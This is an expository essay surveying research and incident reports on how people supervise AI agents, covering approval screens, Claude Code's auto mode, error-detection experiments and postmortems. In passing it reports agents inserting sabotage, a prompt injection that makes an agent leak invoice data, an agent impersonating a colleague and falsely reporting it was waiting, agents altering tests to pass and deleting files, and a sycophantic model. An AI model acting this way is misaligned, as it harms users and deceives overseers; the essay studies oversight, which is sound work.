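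OpenAI's activation classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it, which is the kind of automatic response Bainbridge wanted for failures that unfold within seconds. People then make the decisions that can wait, such as whether the threshold blocks too many legitimate requests.

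## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

An accurate indicator helps only if people use it well, and showing them more information can make them worse at catching errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some people saw how the model weighted each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the features and the model's prediction. People who saw the weights of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

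Later research suggests that the effect depends on what people see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can make people rely on AI too much unless the explanations make its answers easier to verify. The weights in the pricing experiments did little to help people verify predictions, because they were the same for every apartment and couldn't show which prediction was wrong.

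An AI agent produces much more to review than a price and a few weights, and researchers have recently begun to test whether people can find its errors.

### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, which was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

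People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The paper gives no comparable rate for visible failures, but such a rate would mean little because nobody could hand in a task until its checks passed.

In one task, the agent had to work out what gym members owed from their charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. But a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, and with this code it didn't. The researchers traced how far people got towards such a test in each of the 71 tasks:

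| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The person did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
| The checking addressed a risk in the requirements | 40 | 62% |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The person fixed it | 26 | 87% |

People fixed two more defects by other routes. By far the most common failure was running only checks that weren't relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, people only did things like rerun an existing example or ask the agent to check its own code. Failures at later stages were less common, but in five tasks people had evidence of the defect in front of them and didn't realise what it meant.

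People were also usually unaware that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. An employer therefore learns little by asking operators whether they are sure.

An operator's activity is not a good guide to whether she has caught a defect either. People spent a larger share of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than in tasks where they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time presumably went on repairs. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

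Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that people need the skills of the job to check an agent's work and that using agents doesn't teach those skills, which fits Bainbridge's worry about lost practice.

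After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check, but they chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. This is encouraging for training with feedback. However, one participant concluded from the feedback that "there might be a trap in the questions", which few people would suspect in ordinary work.

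Detection rates ranged from 75% for the ignored refunds to 8% for code that wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes, so a different choice of defects could have produced an average very different from 39%.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Several people said that a visible failure had made them check later work more carefully, and the results give this some support. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task containing the defect came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people check carefully again and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

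There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so large or so brief. The 11 tasks came from only six people. People fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure, so if a failure made them more alert for a while, detection should later fall back to roughly that level, not to 9%. Differences between tasks don't explain the gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for them, but chance or the particular six people may have exaggerated it.

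The general idea is plausible, because people in the older complacency experiments also relaxed when automation worked consistently. But this result isn't enough to justify setting a schedule for planted errors.

### Faster reviews without better judgement

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

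In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or send it messages. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

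In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The cart held only two, but the person believed the log. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they assumed that a light showed a valve's position, when it showed only the command sent to the valve.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. These figures are only suggestive, because the tasks differed between designs. People's explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mainly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible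 plan doesn't guarantee that the agent carried out each step correctly.

In the last study, twelve new people judged whether the agent's answers were right, using either the ordinary trace or a redesigned one. The redesign added a list of requirements and assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Half the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

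Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to find an error, when people found it | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
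| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People made 48 judgements with each display, so the difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements. Going by the paper's averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so both extra correct judgements were about answers that were right. The redesign therefore didn't increase the number of errors people caught, though a study this small could have missed a moderate improvement.

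The other two effects are uncertain as well. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. If the rise in confidence is real, the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A real system that generates its checklist from the agent's reasoning would have the same problem. Ticks based on independent evidence might work better, but this study didn't test them.

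### What an approval request should contain

People in these experiments mostly judged finished work. An operator who approves individual actions can prevent harm, but a single action may not contain the information she needs.

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instructions.

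They compared four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
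| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen connected the relevant events in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It didn't show whether this was allowed, so people still had to compare the statement with the instructions.

People also approved fewer harmless actions, but they seem to have become better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones, not just more suspicious. Sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last screen, counting refusals of unsafe actions as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms.

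Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points over the first three screens, and by another 8.3 when the same facts were organised. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the effect of organising the facts was −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so it could have prevented many unsafe approvals or slightly increased them. The larger drop is unlikely to be due to chance if its uncertainty is similar, at roughly 12 points either way. However, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

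The last screen did no better than the plain log when an action was unsafe because of a connection that ran through several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with each. One sentence may be too short to explain a connection like this.

Whether the extra detail is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Out of 100,000 requests, the last screen would prevent about 31 of the 55 unsafe approvals that people would give with the short description. But people would also refuse about 5,800 more harmless requests and spend about 470 more hours deciding. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits that are easy to undo. People who see almost nothing but harmless requests might also stop reading the screen, which would remove much of the benefit.

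Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that would supply the facts for such a screen. When it blocked suspicious actions by itself, one of the agents carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. When the researchers withheld some of the event records, blocking every uncertain case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. These results suggest leaving clear cases to software and asking a person when the software lacks evidence. They don't show that software does better than people, because the attacks differed from the scenarios that people judged.

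### Adding facts, organising them and signalling failure

Extra information helped people who approved actions but hurt people who estimated apartment prices, probably because only the first group's information could reveal a mistake. A log looks different when raw invoice data goes into a file than when only totals do. The pricing model's weights were the same whether its prediction was good or terrible. Before adding anything to a screen, a designer can ask whether it would look different if something were wrong.

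The evidence that organising information saves time is fairly consistent. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about recorded agent traces, such as how long the agent had spent on something or which files it had produced. Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with a new display and 145 seconds with an existing one. They also answered 93% of questions correctly with the new display and 80% with the existing one, although one very low score with the existing display contributed to that gap.

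Yet these people received the questions and some guidance on where to find the answers, whereas an operator has to come up with the questions herself. In the study of silent defects, the most common failure was not thinking of the relevant test, even though people had plenty of ways to test the code. A better layout helps an operator find a known fact faster, but it doesn't necessarily help her work out which fact to look for. A list of requirements that nobody has checked yet might help her more than a tidier history of the agent's actions.

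Signalling a failure helps people notice it, but they can still ignore the signal. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with over 100 developers in which a coding agent inserted sabotage into their code. Overall, 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alert.

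The visible failures in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were harder to ignore, because people couldn't continue until the checks passed. Since the failure signal came with this block, we can't tell from the experiment how well the signal would have worked alone. The sabotage result suggests that the block matters a lot. It seems sensible to stop the agent until someone has dealt with a warning if that warning is usually right, but the same rule would bring work to a halt if most warnings were false.

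### Several agents at once

A dashboard is most useful when one person supervises several agents, but few experiments have tested this. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers two sets of six programming tasks, with 20 minutes for each set. For one set, they used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. For the other, they also had a planning tool, a record of each agent's work and a dashboard that marked agents as running, finished or waiting for an answer.

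With the new tools, participants completed 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2 and ran up to 3.3 agents at once instead of 2.3. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2. But their ratings of how well their interventions had redirected the agents (3.9 and 4.1) and how much in control they felt (3.9 and 4.3) hardly changed. They rated the dashboard's usefulness 6.9 out of 7.

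The developers evidently had a better idea of which agent was waiting for them. The experiment didn't measure whether they would have noticed an agent doing something wrong, because the researchers planted no faults and didn't require people to review the code. One developer preferred working without the new tools, partly because they were "not thinking as hard" with them. A dashboard that lets people run more agents also leaves them less time for each, so it could increase both output and missed errors.

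### Seventeen days at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment, a 17-day customer service trial that the Chinese company Alibaba ran in August 2024. The trial randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that answered routine customer chats, while they also answered other customers themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. On average, workers handled about three chats at once.

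Supervisors could take over a chat whenever they wanted, and software also told them to take over when it detected a problem. Humans took over 7,195 of the 11,069 chats that the agent started. Software triggered 81% of these takeovers. Supervisors initiated the other 19% themselves, even though they had a monitoring screen and were responsible for the result.

Customers rated routine chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when the agent handled them under supervision than when people did all the work. This comparison is reliable because Alibaba assigned the workers at random. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. They rated the supervisors' other chats slightly higher than the same kind of chats handled by workers without an agent, probably because the supervisors had more attention to spare.

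To find out when taking over helped, the researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

| Who or what triggered the takeover | Chats | Difference in rating | Difference in duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: the problem was beyond the agent | 4,879 | No clear difference | 19% longer |
| Software: the customer was frustrated | 954 | −0.93 | 41% longer |
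| The worker | 1,362 | −0.52 | 10% longer |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −0.86 | 65% shorter |

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to timing. Alarms about frustration tended to come late in a chat, and workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier. This fits the idea of a time budget, since even a correct alarm can come too late to help much.

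However, the matching probably makes the late takeovers look worse than they were. Every chat in the second row had a frustrated customer, while many customers in the matched chats never became frustrated, even though the chats were similar beforehand. Workers may also have chosen to take over the chats that looked easiest to rescue. The table therefore doesn't show how much better the late cases would have gone with an earlier alarm. Alibaba could find out by randomly varying the alarm's sensitivity.

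Pay may also have played a part. Pay for routine chats depended only on their number, while pay for other chats also depended on quality, so the workers had less financial reason to put effort into rescuing a routine chat.

### The experiment that is missing

The studies differ too much for a single detection rate to summarise them. The table includes the final comparison by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues but not their two earlier studies.

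| Study | Who took part | How often something was wrong | When people looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | 4 of 6 tasks | After the agent had written the code |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | Half of the answers | After the agent had finished |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Half of the requests | Before each action, in prepared scenarios |
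| Zhao and colleagues | 8 people | No planted faults | After the agent had finished |
| Long and colleagues | 16 developers | No planted faults | Live, with about three agents |
| Wang and colleagues | 302 customer service workers | 65% of chats needed a takeover | Live, over 17 days |

In the studies that measured whether people caught planted or known errors, at least half of the cases contained an error, whereas a real operator may see one serious fault in thousands of tasks. People would probably detect a smaller share of such rare faults, as they did in the vigilance experiments. However, operators who work with the same system every day may learn what its normal behaviour looks like, which isn't possible in an hour-long experiment.

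None of these experiments combines several agents, many hours of monitoring, rare faults and a known time when each fault became visible. The trial at Alibaba comes closest, but most of its takeovers followed an alarm, and its supervisors rarely had to search for a hidden fault. Zhao and colleagues leave for future work experiments in which people steer several agents in real time.

Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. With one silent fault in each eight-hour shift, 50 operators working two shifts each would face 100 faults. If they caught 39, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more because operators vary in skill. Running half of the shifts without the dashboard would show whether it had a large effect. The researchers would need nearly 800 shifts to reliably detect an improvement from 39% to 49%.

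## Usage records and interviews on supervising AI agents

Most of the experiments were short, and participants knew they were being studied. Usage records cover months of ordinary work by people with their own files at stake. The most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked for the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

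### Nearly every request gets a yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. It points out that users are much more critical of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of them.

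A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. A careless reviewer who refused 3% at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would let through 97% of the harmful requests.

The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because people can have many reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different design, but little reason to reject a request to list some files. Still, it suggests that users object when they can judge what the agent is proposing.

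The approval rate also leaves out actions that run without a request, which many users allow. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can, for example, delete files. 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used bypass mode, which turns the requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

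Approval requests are common in other products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found them in 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may touch, and 14 let them write rules. The paper counted no system that used AI to check each action against what the user wanted, although Anthropic had already released auto mode, which does roughly that. A classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it looks dangerous and the user doesn't seem to have authorised it.

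In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. In this mode, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This largely changes the user's role from approving actions to responding when software finds a problem.

### More automatic approval, but also more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses millions of interactions to examine how users' habits change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The share of steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

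People may oversee the agent less as they get used to it. Anthropic thinks they instead stop approving each step and intervene when needed. The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often, although their rate of 9% is almost twice the 5% for less experienced users.

The two averages don't show whether people supervise sessions that run on automatic approval, because the interruptions may come from other sessions. Suppose experienced users interrupt 2% of steps in automatic sessions and 14% in the rest. If 40% of equally long sessions are automatic, the average is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 14% ≈ 9%. This would match Anthropic's figures, even though people hardly supervised the automatic sessions.

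Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals, since users who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse them and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions also aren't a random sample of new users. They liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

Other data could tell the two readings apart:

| Measurement | If users step in when needed | If users oversee less |
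|---|---|---|
| Interruptions in fully automatic sessions | At least as common as in other sessions | Rare |
| Delay between a wrong step and the interruption | Short | Long, or the user learns of the problem from the result |
| Share of harmful steps stopped, as the same users gain experience | Steady or rising | Falling |

A company could get the first measurement from logs it already has. The others require knowing which steps were wrong, so the company would need to plant faults or have experts review a sample of sessions.

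To step in when needed, users also need a visible reason to do so. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full traces of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on benchmark tasks rather than in ordinary use. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap before it showed in the result was another 67% of the run. In a 60-step run, an error at about step 11 would become obvious 40 steps later, so a user who waited for an obvious symptom would lose most of the run.

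In 72% of the failed runs, there was earlier evidence against the error, and in most of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person reading the trace could have caught this early. The 72% probably overestimates how often people would catch an error, because the AI model was searching for the cause of failure in runs already known to have failed.

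### Whether the approvals were right

Usage logs record whether a person approved an action but not whether they should have. To test whether people refuse dangerous actions, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

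In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were only four or five times as likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command as a harmless one. The volunteers who tried different approval screens did much better, refusing at least 45% of unsafe actions. Half of the requests those volunteers saw were unsafe, while the testers saw one unsafe request per session. The gap fits the finding that people miss more of the things they rarely see, although the participants and the screens also differed.

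Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but unless Anthropic chose the timing at random, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

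The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects would probably do somewhat better. It is hard to say how much better, but they would have to do about six times as well to match auto mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes in person, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work.

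Anthropic was arguing for its own product's new default, and some other results are less favourable. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) used a different standard and replayed 50 real sessions from another coding tool. Auto mode stopped six of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In one session, it let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another, because it treats most local file operations as safe.

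Li and colleagues built a competing tool, and they acknowledge that auto mode isn't designed to track the limits of a user's earlier consent. Their result still shows that an assessment of auto mode depends heavily on what counts as a wrong approval, since a command that is harmless in most projects may be one that a particular user would have refused.

### What 290 reports of damaged files can show

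Some approvals lead to harm that people report publicly. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness not yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 and then checked its work.

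User review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, actions had run on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. The two groups add up to 111, so six reports belong to both.

The two problems need different remedies. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. Even a careful user can't tell from the request whether the script is harmful, so the screen has to show what the command would change. A better screen doesn't help people who have turned the requests off. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its protection against deletions so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

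These figures can't show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than manual approval. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports (28%), and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which is about what one might expect if the two were equally dangerous. But the reports cover 13 products over two years, some describe a weakness without any session in which it caused harm, and people who lose files may not mention their settings. Like accident reports, they also can't give a rate for any product or mode. Claude Code appears in more reports than any other agent, but that may only be because more people use it or its users report more problems.

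The reports are more useful for showing how interventions fail. Among those that made clear when users noticed the harm, 83% described users noticing it immediately. The share is probably lower for misuse in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. Yet among reports that said whether recovery was possible, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of the data. Noticing immediately didn't help these users, because the time they had to intervene had already run out.

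Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes at the end. Holding changes back gives people far more time to intervene and lets them review what happened to their files instead of guessing a command's effects. Rejecting changes can't undo a password leak, so the system prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

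### How developers describe their own supervision

Logs of approvals and interruptions miss the supervision that takes place before an agent starts. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described setting limits on the agent in advance, as well as planning with it and reviewing its work. Someone who automatically approves everything on an isolated copy of a project looks negligent in these logs, but may be more careful than someone who approves each command on a live system.

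Many of the developers also said the agent's code was difficult to review, and some described taking a shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The study characterises their goal as efficient rather than perfect oversight. But passing tests can be a poor guarantee, since several of the file reports describe agents that altered tests to make them pass.

Of the study's 17 participants, 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Developers elsewhere were often reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. Most participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and the researchers expect less experienced people to find supervision harder. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist but not of how common they are.

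For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conducted 18 interviews and surveyed 115 practitioners. Participants said their decisions on permission requests depended on how risky and broad the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, access to sensitive data and anything outside the task. They understood the agent mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what it did out of view. Time pressure also affected how closely they looked.

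These answers help explain why repeated approval need not mean trust. Suppose a developer approves the same kind of deletion twenty times. Perhaps she has read each request and trusts the agent with such deletions. Or she may be tired, in a hurry, working on a copy where mistakes do no harm, or planning to check everything at the end. Only the first explanation would justify letting the agent make such deletions on a live database without asking.

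Software that learns from a user's approvals can't determine why the user gave them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Anthropic found a related problem with auto mode. In most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. The same confusion would contribute to the training loop that Mitchell and her co-authors worry about, in which developers count a tired reviewer's approvals as success.

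Refusals are ambiguous too. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may object only to that deletion or to deleting anything to solve the problem. If the agent acts on the narrower meaning, it may try to delete the files one by one. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say which they mean.

People sometimes admit that they don't read approval requests carefully. When Li and colleagues screened 16 people for their study, 13 said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, is too small and selective to show how common the habit is. During the study, the same people chose "Always Allow" in only 13% of their decisions on an ordinary approval screen. They may have been more careful because researchers were recording them, or they may have described a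 habit they follow only some of the time.

### Harm that never happened

People often misreport their own work in ways they can't notice. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, although the developers believed they had become more productive. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people reviewed AI-written code differently from how they had intended. An operator who says she checks every risky action may sincerely believe it and still be mistaken.

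Logs are more reliable than interviews about what people did, but they can't show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the night operator had paused the cleanup agent at 2:12, before it deleted the only good copies of the records. The log entry would be the same as if she had paused it to change how the files were named. A count of interruptions would include both pauses, although only the first saved the records.

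An action that software blocked is easier to judge than one that a person interrupted, because the log contains the exact command, while a person often interrupts an agent before it has written its next command. At Anthropic, auto mode once stopped Claude from carrying out deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An engineer can read those commands and work out what they would have done.

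A company could fill part of this gap by letting the interrupted agent continue on a copy of the system. It would need to do this several times because the agent may act differently each time. If the cleanup agent deleted the wrong customers in eight out of ten runs, the pause very probably prevented harm. If it never did, the operator had interrupted a harmless run. The company could test approvals the same way, by first running a sample of approved commands on a copy and asking the user whether the result is what she meant to allow.

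## Incident reports from AI services and AI developers

A usage log seldom shows whether an interruption prevented harm. Incident reports start from harm that did happen, so a company can search its records to work out how its staff responded. The key moments are when staff could first have seen a sign of trouble, when they noticed a problem, when they diagnosed it correctly, and when their actions first reduced the harm.

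### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and tried it on a small number of users. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because it gave the test results and user response more weight than the experts' vague concerns.

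OpenAI compares versions of a model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also used such ratings to train this update, so they were a less independent check than they seemed. Training pushed the model towards answers that people like, and the trial then checked whether people liked them. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, flattery could improve the ratings. This resembles the feedback loop that Mitchell and her co-authors warn about, except that the ratings came from ordinary users, not people overseeing an agent. OpenAI thinks the ratings contributed to the problem along with other changes, but calls this an early assessment.

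Staff watched usage and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could do this without first knowing the cause because the previous version worked. At Knight Capital, by contrast, going back to older code spread the fault.

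OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns like the testers' even when the metrics look good. Whether this is wise depends on how often testers have doubts about harmless updates. If one update in 20 is bad and testers have doubts about 10 of the 20, at most one of those 10 doubts is justified. If they have doubts about only two, one of the two could be justified. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is too few to tell how often testers doubt harmless ones. It could record testers' doubts before each release and later compare them with what users experienced.

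### Three faults that looked like normal variation

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.
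- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.
- On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), new code exposed a hidden fault that sometimes made a model discard its most likely next word. Anthropic removed the code from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September.

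Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average score. On a 1,000-question test, for example, a model might normally get 80% right but only 60% when its requests go to the wrong server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the score by 0.16 points, while chance alone moves it by about 1.3 points from one test to the next. Misrouting 16% would lower it by only 3.2 points. If the test requests don't take the same route as users' requests, the score won't change. Anthropic now plans to test quality continuously on the systems that serve users.

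The average also didn't show which users were affected. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Users' complaints were a better signal than the tests, but at first Anthropic's staff couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. A graph of complaints and changes on one time axis might have helped, but it would have shown several possible causes,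 since Anthropic had made other changes that week, and the oldest fault was by then more than three weeks old.

The public status page also reported the fixes slightly too early. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) stated that the company had deployed mitigations for each cause and saw no ongoing issues. Anthropic finished rolling out the routing fix on its own platform by 16 September, so a user who still got bad answers on the 13th may have wrongly ruled out the routing fault as the cause.

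### Robotaxis that all asked for help

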